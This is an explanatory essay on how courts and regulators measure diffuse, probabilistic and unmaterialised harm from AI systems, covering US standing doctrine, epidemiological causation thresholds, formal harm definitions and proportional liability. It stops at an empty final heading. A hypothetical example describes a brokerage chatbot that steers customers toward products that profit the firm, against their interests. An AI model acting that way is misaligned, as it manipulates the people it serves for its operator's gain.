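# Measuring diffuse and uncertain harm from AI systems for courts and regulators

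## What has to be measured and what the figure is for

Courts and regulators that deal with a harmful product usually have to say how much harm it did. They use the figure to decide whether a lawsuit may go ahead, compensate people, set penalties, pay for repairs and deter future wrongdoing. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the figure unusually hard to estimate, because a single system can serve millions of people. A fault in it may cost each of them a trivial sum, injure a few people whom nobody can identify, or do no harm for years and then cause a disaster.

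*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the AI harms that US legislators have tried to address into six groups, including biased decisions, loss of privacy, security threats and psychological injury. Harms in several of these groups are hard to measure. An algorithm that charges customers different prices for the same product may take only a little from each, and when a teenager self-harms after talking to a chatbot, it is hard to establish how far the chatbot was the cause. Lawyers faced such problems long before AI, in disputes over pollution, drugs and price-fixing, and most of the available methods were developed in those disputes. The largest recent test of these methods is the 2026 litigation over Meta's recommendation and engagement systems.

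### Three cases worth $5 million each

Suppose a pricing system overcharges one million users by $5 each (case A). This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over many people who each lose little. The company's records show who paid too much, and the losses total $5 million.

A different system gives each of its one million users an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of an injury valued at $500,000, and causes them no other loss (case B). About ten people suffer the injury because of the system. Others suffer the same injury for unrelated reasons, and no medical test can tell the two groups apart. Lawyers call this probabilistic harm, meaning harm that some members of a group have suffered, or very likely have, though nobody can say which members.

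In case C, a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster. It has hurt no one so far, so the risk is unmaterialised. In 999 years out of 1,000 there is nothing to compensate, and in the remaining year the loss is a thousand times the annual average.

Expected harm, the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, totals $5 million across the people exposed in every case (for case C, $5 million a year). An economist choosing which fault to fix first might well be indifferent, but courts treat the cases differently. They readily recognise a $5 overcharge as a loss, though it is too small to be worth suing over. An injured user in case B has half a million dollars at stake but cannot show that the system was to blame. The disaster has not happened, so there are no victims to bring a claim.

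Regulators face case C more often than its unusual numbers might suggest. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates emerging risks that have already produced documented harms from others that remain uncertain but could be severe. Policymakers therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

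### What each enforcer needs the figure for

To sue in a US federal court, a private plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact" under the doctrine of standing. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that judges may turn a claim away for lack of such an injury even where Congress has created a right to sue. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, describe harm as a gatekeeper for this reason. A loss of five dollars is enough, but a user in case B who has so far suffered only a raised risk of injury may well lack standing, however serious that injury would be. State courts generally have no such requirement, so whether a claim can proceed can depend on where the plaintiff files it.

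Once a claim is past the gate, the figure sets compensation, and its size then matters a great deal. Case A calls for a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims, since only the combined sum can pay for the lawyers. Citron and Solove think class actions are an imperfect answer. Many settle quickly because litigation is expensive, and much of the money goes to the lawyers. When they do not settle, small sums across millions of people can add up to totals out of proportion to the wrong. Congress has sometimes set a minimum award by statute so that plaintiffs do not have to calculate their losses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, sets $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations. In case A, that would mean an award of $100 million to $1 billion for a loss of $5 million. Judges have been wary of such provisions. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), a federal department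 had disclosed benefit claimants' Social Security numbers, and the Supreme Court refused the Privacy Act's minimum award to a claimant who could not prove actual damages.

Public enforcers have less to measure, because many of the statutes that regulators and state attorneys general (the states' chief law officers) enforce do not mention harm. A civil penalty is money owed to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not it matches any loss, so an attorney general may need little more than a count of violations.

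The main exception is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, when it accuses a company of an "unfair" practice. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency set three tests: the injury must be substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The agency said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms", but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people" or raises a significant risk of concrete harm. The footnote fits case A exactly. It may also cover cases B and C, though the agency gave no number for "significant". Congress later required in the statute that a practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury", and a one-in-a-thousand chance is hard to call "likely".

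The FTC does not ordinarily find a practice unfair because of emotional harm, which excludes much of what people complain about in chatbots and social media feeds. The agency also weighs benefits against injury, so it needs a net figure. If the pricing system in case A overcharges one million people by $5 each and saves another million $6 each, the overcharged customers still have a loss to claim for, but the agency may have no unfair practice to pursue.

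Regulators can most easily manage without a harm figure, but they have the fewest staff to spare and do not bring many cases. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls and junk faxes, the federal regulator received 47,704 complaints and issued 23 citations in one year that Citron and Solove cite. Private litigants, whom Congress recruited to fill the gap, do most of the enforcing, but they face the strictest demand for a harm figure.

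A court that orders repair through abatement, a remedy that stops or cleans up a continuing public harm at the defendant's expense, has to know what the work will cost. That may be far less or far more than people lost. Correcting the price algorithm in case A might take an engineer an afternoon. Treating a population for an injury that a system has made more common could cost more than any court would award the injured.

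Deterrence depends on how much a company expects to pay when it decides how to behave. If the company in case A thinks it has a one in five chance of getting caught, a $5 million award has an expected cost of $1 million, and the overcharge remains profitable. Curl and Rozenshtein draw on criminology to argue that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so spending money on detection may achieve more than raising the maximum fine. They also point out that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, both compensates the injured and makes companies careful through the threat of having to pay. These two purposes may require different amounts. On Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Citron and Solove's article points out that Congress sets up compensation schemes when its goal is deterrence.

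### The counterfactual and the attributable fraction

Every figure for loss rests on a comparison with a counterfactual, or but-for world: what would have happened without the wrongful conduct. In case A the comparison is with the price that customers would otherwise have paid. In case B nobody can make the comparison person by person, so epidemiologists make it between groups. The relative risk (RR) is how many times more often an outcome occurs among exposed people than among similar unexposed people, and the attributable fraction is the share of cases among the exposed that would not have occurred without the exposure:

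attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that in case B the injury occurs in 20 of every million people who do not use the system and in 30 of its one million users. The relative risk is 30/20, or 1.5, and the attributable fraction is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so ten of the 30 injuries among users are due to the system. The system's share of all injuries in the country is the attributable fraction multiplied by the proportion of injured people who were users, a step that *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* sets out for workplace exposures. If half of the injured people were users, the share is one sixth.

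These are standard tools in court. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains relative risk and attributable risk in a manual written for US judges. But the division is accurate only if the two groups really are similar. *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* states that subtracting one group's rate from the other's assumes all other causes of the injury act equally on both. If heavy users of an app were already lonelier or more anxious than non-users, the app did not cause all ten of the extra injuries.

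Even a perfect estimate fits awkwardly with the ordinary civil standard of proof, under which a plaintiff must show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the injury. According to an article on epidemiological evidence hosted by PBS, this is usually translated as a relative risk above two, the point at which the fraction passes 50%. Each of the thirty injured users has only a one-in-three probability that the system caused the injury, so all thirty lose, and the company pays nothing for the ten injuries it did cause. If the background rate were instead 5 in a million, fifteen users would suffer the injury, the relative risk would be 3 and the fraction would be two thirds. On this reasoning all fifteen would win and the company would pay $7.5 million, although the system did $5 million of harm in both cases.

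Lawyers who make this translation may also read the fraction as the probability that the exposure caused one person's illness, a mistake that *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes as common. Courts count an exposure as a cause if the illness would otherwise have happened later or not at all, but the formula counts only extra cases. If a user falls ill at fifty instead of sixty because of the system, the system is a cause in the legal sense, even though the illness may add nothing to the total number of cases by the end of a long study.

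### Harm as a shortfall from a default

The but-for test does not settle which alternative to compare with when the defendant could have acted in several other ways. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, tried to close this gap with a formal definition, partly because autonomous systems have no informal sense of harm to rely on. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and add a default utility, the level the person could reasonably expect. Under their definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both the default and what some alternative act would have brought.

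Their companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022), supplies the amount. Write *u* for the utility of what happened, *u′* for that of the alternative outcome and *d* for the default. Then

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*)

with the alternative that gives the largest result. Their example is a tip. Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to pay a tip. If she leaves all of it she does no harm, because she could not have done better. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With $30 in her wallet, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, even though $30 would have pleased the waiter more.

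Whether an outcome counts as harm depends mostly on the default it is compared with, and people choose that default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened under a human reader, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. More data would not settle the dispute, because the two sides agree on the facts. Beckers and colleagues regard it as a merit of their definition that it shows the dispute to be about the default. This is useful to a court, but it leaves the judge to decide a question of policy, when the parties may have expected a calculation.

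Another of their examples shows how much the choice of comparison can change the measured harm. Half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. One drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed a rival definition, compare each drug with no treatment and find that the milder drug harms nobody and the riskier one harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues compare each drug with every alternative, including the other drug, and get 16% for the milder drug and 20% for the riskier one.

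#### Why adding up can mislead

The obvious way to get from harm to one person to harm to a whole population is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and sum over everyone, as in the three $5 million cases. Beckers and colleagues argue that this can give answers that few people would accept, partly because people do not weigh harms strictly by their probability. They discuss the philosopher Alastair Norcross's puzzle about three events: one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. Most people consider the death worse than the headaches. They consider the headaches worse than the risk when it comes from driving to the pharmacy for a painkiller, but consider the same risk worse than the single death when it comes from a poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues explain this apparent circle by saying that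 people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and inflate the unfamiliar risk of the gas. Their formula can account for this by replacing each probability with a weighted one.

Whether a regulator should use the public's weights is a separate question. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack, and the net effect was more deaths. An agency that used the public's weights would have made the same error. Beckers and colleagues themselves say that policymakers must balance how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

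Their other reason concerns who is harmed. Take two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people chosen at random, and the other harms the 1,000 members of an identifiable group (their example is poor African Americans). The total is 1,000 units in both cases, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Beckers and colleagues propose listing in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, and adding a penalty to the total whenever the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the penalty is 500. Under the random policy, every person has an expected harm of 0.01 before anyone is picked, so the average for every listed group is also 0.01 and the total stays at 1,000. Under the targeted policy, the group's average is 1 and the population's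 is 0.01, so the penalty applies and the total rises to 1,500.

The data don't determine the margin, the penalty or the list of groups, and the paper presents its work as a first step. If every available policy harms some listed group, the method reverts to plain sums. The objection is also stronger for some uses of a figure than for others. A regulator choosing between two designs of a hiring system has good reason to care whether the errors fall on one group. A court working out what a company owes to people it has already overcharged can mostly rely on the sum.

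### Four views of what to measure

There are four views on which of these figures enforcement should rest on. The most traditional is that only harm proved for an identified person should count. Others would total the harm to the whole group and divide it afterwards, since some wrongs can be proved only for a group. A third view is that developers should pay for the risk they create, including risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The fourth is that penalties should be imposed for breaking a rule, regardless of any harm that resulted.

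## The view that only harm proved for an identified person should count

This view is modeled on the ordinary lawsuit between two people. One says that the other wronged her, and the court tries to put her where she would have been without the wrong, usually with money. Philosophers call this corrective justice. The defendant pays the claimant because he caused the particular loss she suffered. Paying someone who lost nothing does not compensate anyone, though it may be a useful way to punish the defendant.

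Fairness to the defendant also supports this view. Some of the million customers in case A may have received refunds, and others may have paid a price that the faulty system did not affect. The company can raise these points if it can contest each claim. If a court instead multiplies an average loss by the number of customers, the company may pay for overcharges that never happened. Compensating unharmed people also leaves less money for the injured when the defendant cannot pay everyone in full.

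*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, applies this view to AI, arguing that private plaintiffs should be able to sue only for injuries they have suffered and that regulators should handle all other enforcement. Goldberg and Hansen both work for Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. Their main example is an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people could sue under the law without any injury beyond the violation itself, and cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee, for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees without adequate disclosures.

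Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study in which claimants received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. This compares one claimant's share with a whole legal team's fee, so readers can learn little from it about how the money was divided. Their better argument is that a class action on behalf of uninjured people can harm those who were injured. The settlement may also cover an injured person, who then gets a modest payment and loses the right to sue for the real damage.

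### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

The strongest legal support for this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), which involved a crude automated system. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that checked only consumers' first and last names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In February 2011, a California car dealer ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, saw an alert and refused to sell him a car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it.

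Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter about the list over seven months. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million altogether. An appeals court cut the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months. The Court held that these people had suffered something close to defamation and could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because no potential creditor had received their reports in that period, although their files contained the same misleading alert. Justice Kavanaugh, for the majority, compared their situation to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. If the award per person had stayed the same, the total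 would have fallen to about $9 million.

The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk, because it could have sold their reports at any time. The Court answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, that is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit", and if he hits her, she can sue over the crash. People who face an imminent and substantial risk may ask a federal court for an injunction to prevent the harm, but they cannot claim damages for the risk alone. The Court left open whether someone who knew of a risk could claim for the distress it caused. Nothing showed that these class members knew of the risk, and many would have learned of their injury only when they received compensation for it.

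The majority was less convincing on the evidence. Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that TransUnion had sent out nearly 25% of the class's reports in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. The claim covered 46 months, but the agreed figures covered only seven. If reports had gone out at the same rate in the other 39 months, about three quarters of the 6,332 would have had one sent. The true share was probably lower, because people tend to request their credit file when they are about to borrow, and everyone in the class had requested theirs during the seven months, but it is very unlikely to have been zero. The majority called the claim that some of these reports had been sent "a serious argument" but rejected it because the lawyers had not shown that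 any particular number had gone out. The Court noted that they could have contacted the class members to find out.

Legal history doesn't entirely support this view either. Thomas noted that the first Congress let copyright holders sue without showing any monetary loss. In his account, courts then required proof of damage only when the defendant had broken a duty owed to the whole community, such as by overgrazing public land. The majority didn't fully adopt the view either, since it limited who could claim but not how much. The jury heard only about Ramirez's experience, yet the other 1,852 people could seek damages without proving what loss the alert had caused them.

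### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Philosophers of law disagree about whether a reckless driver harms the people he endangers but does not injure. Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995), denied that bearing a risk is a harm in itself. He argued that a figure such as one in 100,000 describes how often an injury occurs in a class of people, and that belonging to that class does not set back anyone's interests. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that a person's chance of staying unhurt is part of her welfare, so exposure to a risk leaves her worse off even if she is never injured. People often behave as if Finkelstein were right, for example when they pay more for a safer car.

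But that behaviour shows only that a risk is worth avoiding beforehand. Perry's side can accept this and still deny that someone who came through unhurt has lost anything. Compensating people for risk also gives odd results in case B. Each user's extra 1-in-100,000 chance of a $500,000 injury is an expected loss of $5. If the company pays $5 to each of the one million users, it pays $5 million, which equals the harm it did, but the ten people it injured get only $50 between them. If those ten can also claim for their injuries, the company pays for the same harm twice.

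Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, argues that probabilistic information can harm people even without material consequences. In one of his examples, an insurer uses AI to infer health risks from wearable devices and then raises premiums for a whole demographic group, without exposing any one person's data. This example doesn't establish his claim, because a higher premium is an ordinary loss of money. Constant surveillance at work is a better test, because Cofone counts it as a harm when it is exploitative, even if the worker loses neither pay nor job. Someone who accepts only traditional injuries would have to say that this worker has not yet been harmed.

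### Fear and loss of control in European law

European data protection law recognises more kinds of harm than the US Supreme Court did, but each claimant must still prove harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for "non-material" damage. The leading case, *Österreichische Post* (2023), resembles *TransUnion*. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. The algorithm linked one man to a party in a way that offended him, though the postal service had not passed the result to anyone else. He claimed €1,000 for upset and loss of confidence. The EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the rules alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, so he had to prove damage. It also held that national courts may not reject a claim because the damage is too slight.

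In December 2023, after hackers published the Bulgarian revenue agency's data on millions of people, the Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse can be damage if the national judge finds it well founded. A month later, in *MediaMarktSaturn*, it held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. Shop staff in that case had handed a customer's documents to a stranger and recovered them within half an hour, with no sign that the stranger had looked at the data. Later in 2024 the court accepted that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) it accepted fear or annoyance, provided that claimants prove they have these feelings because of the breach.

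An American court in a case like *TransUnion* looks mainly at where the data went. A European court also considers how the breach affected the person, so a class member who had read the letter and worried about it might have had a claim. Most of the 6,332 would probably still have failed, because there was no evidence that they had opened it.

The sums vary widely. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for mere loss of control. Cofone reports that the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims against states, awarded non-material damages for roughly two thirds of privacy violations, and that these awards averaged €16,000 per person. He proposes that courts ask how much distress a reasonable person would have suffered, whatever the claimant felt. That would make awards more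 consistent, but it would weaken the link to one person's proved harm, because everyone affected by the same breach could receive the same amount.

### "More likely than not" and the doubled risk

In case B the injuries are real and serious, and the dispute is over who caused them. American courts faced this problem in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals. A well-known ruling is the federal appeals court's second decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). Children born with incompletely developed limbs sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. About one child in a thousand has such a defect anyway, so the judges required evidence of a rate above two in a thousand among exposed children. Only then would the drug more likely than not be the cause. None of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists claimed a rate that high, and the children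 lost.

Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling that used the same reasoning about a nerve disorder in people vaccinated against swine flu. In 1994 the first edition of the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence gave a relative risk of 2 as the threshold. Schachtman Law notes that the second edition was more nuanced.

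With a threshold of this kind, a small change in relative risk can cause a large change in how much harm counts. The table varies only the relative risk and keeps case B's one million users, background rate of 20 injuries per million people and value of $500,000 per injury.

| Relative risk | Users injured | Injuries the system caused | Harm it did | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | $5 million | $0 |
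| 2.0 | 40 | 20 | $10 million | $0 |
| 2.1 | 42 | 22 | $11 million | $21 million |
| 4.0 | 80 | 60 | $30 million | $40 million |

At a relative risk of 1.5, as in the original case B, nobody recovers damages. At 2.1, the system causes just over 52% of the injuries, and everybody recovers damages, including 20 people who would have been injured anyway. The incentives are also odd. A company whose system has a relative risk of 2.1 can save $21 million by preventing two injuries, but saves nothing more by preventing the other 20 it causes.

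The *Daubert* judges conceded in a footnote that their rule would deny compensation to some people a drug had injured. But they pointed out that if everyone exposed could recover damages, most of the money might go to people the drug had not harmed. They thought some unfairness was inevitable and left the choice to the states.

Evidence about the individual can sometimes help a claimant meet the threshold. The judges imagined a birth defect with a relative risk of 1.5 for smoking and 1.8 for drinking. A plaintiff who smokes but never drinks might compare herself only with other non-drinkers and find that her relative risk from smoking is above 2. Records of what an AI system showed a particular user might help similarly. Without such evidence, a claimant recovers nothing even if there is a substantial chance that the defendant caused the harm. Schachtman Law cites a 2006 Oregon case in which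 a claim over a patient's death failed after the expert witness could not put the chance that treatment would have prevented the death above 30%.

### Why the fraction is not one person's probability

The doubling rule treats the attributable fraction as one patient's probability of causation. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) showed that the two can differ widely. They imagined a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with the 18 expected without the exposure. The 6 excess cases give an attributable fraction of 6/24, or 25%.

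Radiation could have produced these numbers in at least two ways. It might have caused mutations in six soldiers and had no effect on the rest, in which case it harmed a quarter of the 24 patients. Or it might have brought every leukaemia forward by five years. In that case, six soldiers fell ill within the 20 years instead of after them, and the other 18 also lost five years of health, so the radiation harmed all 24. A larger study could not tell these explanations apart, because both predict the same totals. The probability that radiation harmed any one patient could be 25% or 100%, and only knowledge of the biology could narrow it down.

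The doubling rule does worse in another of their examples, in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. If the death rate is constant over time, exposed people then die at exactly twice the rate of unexposed people. The attributable fraction based on those rates is 50%, which is not "more likely than not", so every claim would fail even though the exposure shortened every life.

So a relative risk above 2 can be good evidence for a typical claimant, but one below 2 does not show that the claimant is probably wrong. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, treats the figure calculated from the relative risk as a lower bound on the probability of causation, to be weighed with the other evidence. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* concludes that proof does not require a doubled risk unless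 restrictive biological assumptions hold. The *Daubert* judges were therefore wrong to say that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

Defenders of the rule can answer that the claimant bears the burden of proof, so she should lose if nobody knows the biology, and that researchers can always study narrower groups. This is consistent, but many claimants then lose because the science is incomplete, whether or not the exposure harmed them. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the average years of healthy life that an exposed group has lost. Ordinary epidemiological methods can estimate this average, but it is of little use to a court that requires an identified victim.

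### Awards in the three cases, and the reply on deterrence

Under this view, a court would in principle award the full $5 million in case A, because the company's records show who overpaid and by how much. A class action would be acceptable as a convenient way to try many provable claims together, but a statutory minimum of $100 for a $5 loss would not, since the other $95 doesn't compensate for any loss.

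In case B it awards nothing. The injured users fall short of the threshold, and the others have no claim for having been at risk. The ten people the system injured bear the whole $5 million.

In Case C, too, the company owes nothing until the disaster happens, and then it owes $5 billion. A court is unlikely to grant an injunction beforehand, because a one-in-a-thousand annual chance is hard to call imminent. Expected liability of $5 million a year would still give a company reason to be careful if it could pay the full $5 billion, but few companies could.

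Critics object that such a system deters too little. Its defenders reply that deterrence is a job for public authorities. The US Supreme Court said in *TransUnion* that the executive branch should decide how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers, because private plaintiffs and their lawyers do not answer to the public. Judge Jack Weinstein similarly wrote in his 1984 opinion on Agent Orange, a herbicide US forces sprayed in Vietnam, that an agency may regulate a substance on a low probability of harm, but a court needs a probability above 50% before it makes one party pay another. Goldberg and Hansen add that regulators can investigate before they sue and give a well-meaning company the chance to fix a fault. California's attorney general reported that 75% of companies notified of a fault under the state's privacy act came into compliance.

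This is a reasonable answer if regulators have the staff and the power to act without an identified victim. But Goldberg and Hansen would take much of that power away. They would allow financial penalties only where someone used AI maliciously and caused "specific, identifiable harm", and would fully protect companies that comply with the law. A careless company in case B or case C would then have little to fear from private plaintiffs or the state.

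Even a successful claim for proven harm to an identified person may do little to change a company's practices. In 2005 Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion over the same name-matching product, which had confused her with a woman born 27 years later. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The jurors also wrote on the verdict form, urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion began requiring names to match exactly and calling the matches "potential", but it was still not checking dates of birth when Ramirez went to buy his car.

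## The view that harm should be totalled for the group and shared out

In case B, no injured user can show that the system probably caused their injury, but an epidemiologist who looked at all thirty injuries together could tell a court with some confidence that the system caused about ten of them. On this view, that estimate is enough for the court to value ten injuries, order the company to pay for them, and then decide how to divide the money.

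Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, applied this approach to AI in a 2026 article on class actions. Coleman (2026), in *Private Enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Age*, calls it a "convincing, but cautious, case". Wilf-Townsend argues that a group can share litigation costs that would be too high for one victim. A $100,000 claim is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate, but not if experts have to analyse an algorithm first, raising the cost to $200,000. His more original point is that some AI wrongs are impossible for any single victim to prove, however much she spends.

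### The self-dealing chatbot

Wilf-Townsend illustrates what he calls a probabilistic wrong with a hypothetical brokerage that sells investments through a chatbot. The firm has a legal duty to act in its customers' interests, but the chatbot too often recommends the products that earn the firm more. An unbiased chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000 customers, and this one recommended them to 5,000. The bias therefore steered about 1,000 people, but nobody can tell which ones.

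He suggests that a court set a reasonable award for 1,000 people and give each of the 5,000 one fifth of a full share. Under this approach, which lawyers call proportional liability, each possible victim gets the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. If every steered customer lost $1,000, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Firm pays | The 1,000 steered customers get | The other 4,000 get |
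|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer must prove her own case | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional liability | $1 million | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Full award to everyone | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

Only proportional liability makes the firm pay for the harm it did. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a legislature could choose full awards for everyone, for example by making the use of a biased chatbot unlawful in itself. But most automated systems have some bias, and under that rule a firm whose system steered ten customers would owe as much as one whose system steered a thousand.

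This compensates victims poorly, because the real victims get 20% of what they lost and four fifths of the money goes to people who lost nothing. Wilf-Townsend concedes this but answers that the alternatives are to pay nobody or to pay everyone in full. His better defence is that making the firm bear the cost of what it did deters harm. But deterrence only requires the firm to pay, largely regardless of who receives the money. When courts cannot find the victims, they sometimes give damages to a charity or a related cause, a practice known as cy près, and this would deter the firm just as well.

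### Why one customer cannot prove her case

A customer might rerun her conversation on an honest chatbot to try to prove that she was steered. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest chatbot would sometimes recommend the high-profit product to her and sometimes recommend something else. Wilf-Townsend calls this model inconsistency.

In his other example, a video platform's moderation system rejects videos by Black creators about 20% more often than similar videos by others. (He adapted it from a real lawsuit against Google, which a judge dismissed because the allegations fell far short of showing such discrimination.) If a fair system would have rejected 100 of the Black creators' videos, this one rejected 120, so bias accounts for one rejection in six. Running a rejected video through a fair system can't settle whether bias caused the rejection, because engineers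 can build many fair systems that perform equally well overall but disagree about individual videos. Suppose two of them each reject ten videos in a hundred, with only four rejections in common. If a creator's video passes one and fails the other, she is a victim by the first comparison and not by the second, and no fact would determine which comparison is right. This problem, called model multiplicity, would remain even if each system always gave the same answer for the same video.

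Reruns could still help a court divide the money. If a customer's conversation leads to the high-profit product in 10% of runs with honest chatbots, she probably deserves a larger share than a customer whose conversation leads there in 90% of them. Equal shares are only a starting point for a court with no better information.

The total is sensitive to the baseline of 4,000, which market surveys and expert witnesses supply in the example. If the right number were 4,400, an increase of 10%, the number of steered customers would fall from 1,000 to 600 and the firm's bill would fall by 40%. Grouping the claims removes the need to identify victims, but the calculation still requires a good counterfactual, and both sides would spend most of their money fighting over it.

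### Wrongs that exist only in aggregate

Wilf-Townsend also describes what he calls aggregate wrongs, in which a company wrongs a group without doing anything that would count as the same wrong to any one member. He imagines a Minor Authors' Guild, whose members have each written one unsuccessful book. A company trains a language model on all their books without permission, and a court finds that this was unlawful. The members ask for the profits the company made from their work. The company shows that leaving out any one book would not have changed how well the model worked or how much the company earned, so it owes that book's author nothing. The members show that the model would have been too poor to sell if the company had left out all of their books.

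Both are right, but ordinary class action law favours the company because it treats a class as a collection of individual claims, and here each claim is worth zero. Wilf-Townsend thinks that courts could extend the law of unjust enrichment, which has always been flexible, but that legislatures would have to create a new kind of liability in other fields. He expects similar disputes over privacy, since one person's data may be almost worthless to a company, while data from millions of people lets it infer much about anyone.

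Porat and Posner, in *Aggregation and Law*, found the same reluctance across the legal system. If a plaintiff brings two independent claims, each with a 40% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. She will usually lose anyway, because courts test each claim alone. She will also usually lose if her two complaints would justify a remedy together but each is too minor to justify one alone. Porat and Posner also list many exceptions, so the rule is less firm than judges sometimes suggest.

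The minor authors have a harder problem than the brokerage customers. Suppose the training data also included a large group of news articles and a large group of textbooks, and the model would have been unsaleable without either. Each of the three groups is then a but-for cause of the whole profit, and the owners of each could claim all of it. A court would need a rule for dividing the profit among them, and the but-for test does not supply one. The size of the harm here depends on who joins the lawsuit, whereas in the chatbot example it is definite and only the victims' identities are unknown.

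### Proportional and market-share liability before AI

David Rosenberg addressed the same problem in a 1984 article on mass exposure to toxic products. He argued that courts should award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, without requiring individual proof. He wanted companies to pay for exactly the harm they cause. Under his proposal, a company in case B would save $500,000 for every injury it prevented, whether its system's relative risk was 1.5 or 4, which would remove the odd incentives of the more-likely-than-not rule.

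The California Supreme Court had taken a related step in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years Sindell could not show which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 10% of the market would pay about 10% of every such award, which over many cases should roughly match the harm its pills had done.

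Market-share liability is easier to defend than proportional liability. If DES caused Sindell's illness, the only doubt was which company had made the drug she was exposed to, so no money went to people the drug had not harmed. In the chatbot case, the responsible firm is known, but it is unclear which customers were harmed. American courts have been reluctant to extend market-share liability to such cases. Wilf-Townsend hopes that new AI statutes will give legislatures a reason to reconsider, partly because many proposals require audits, which would produce the group-level evidence these claims need.

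### "Trial by formula"

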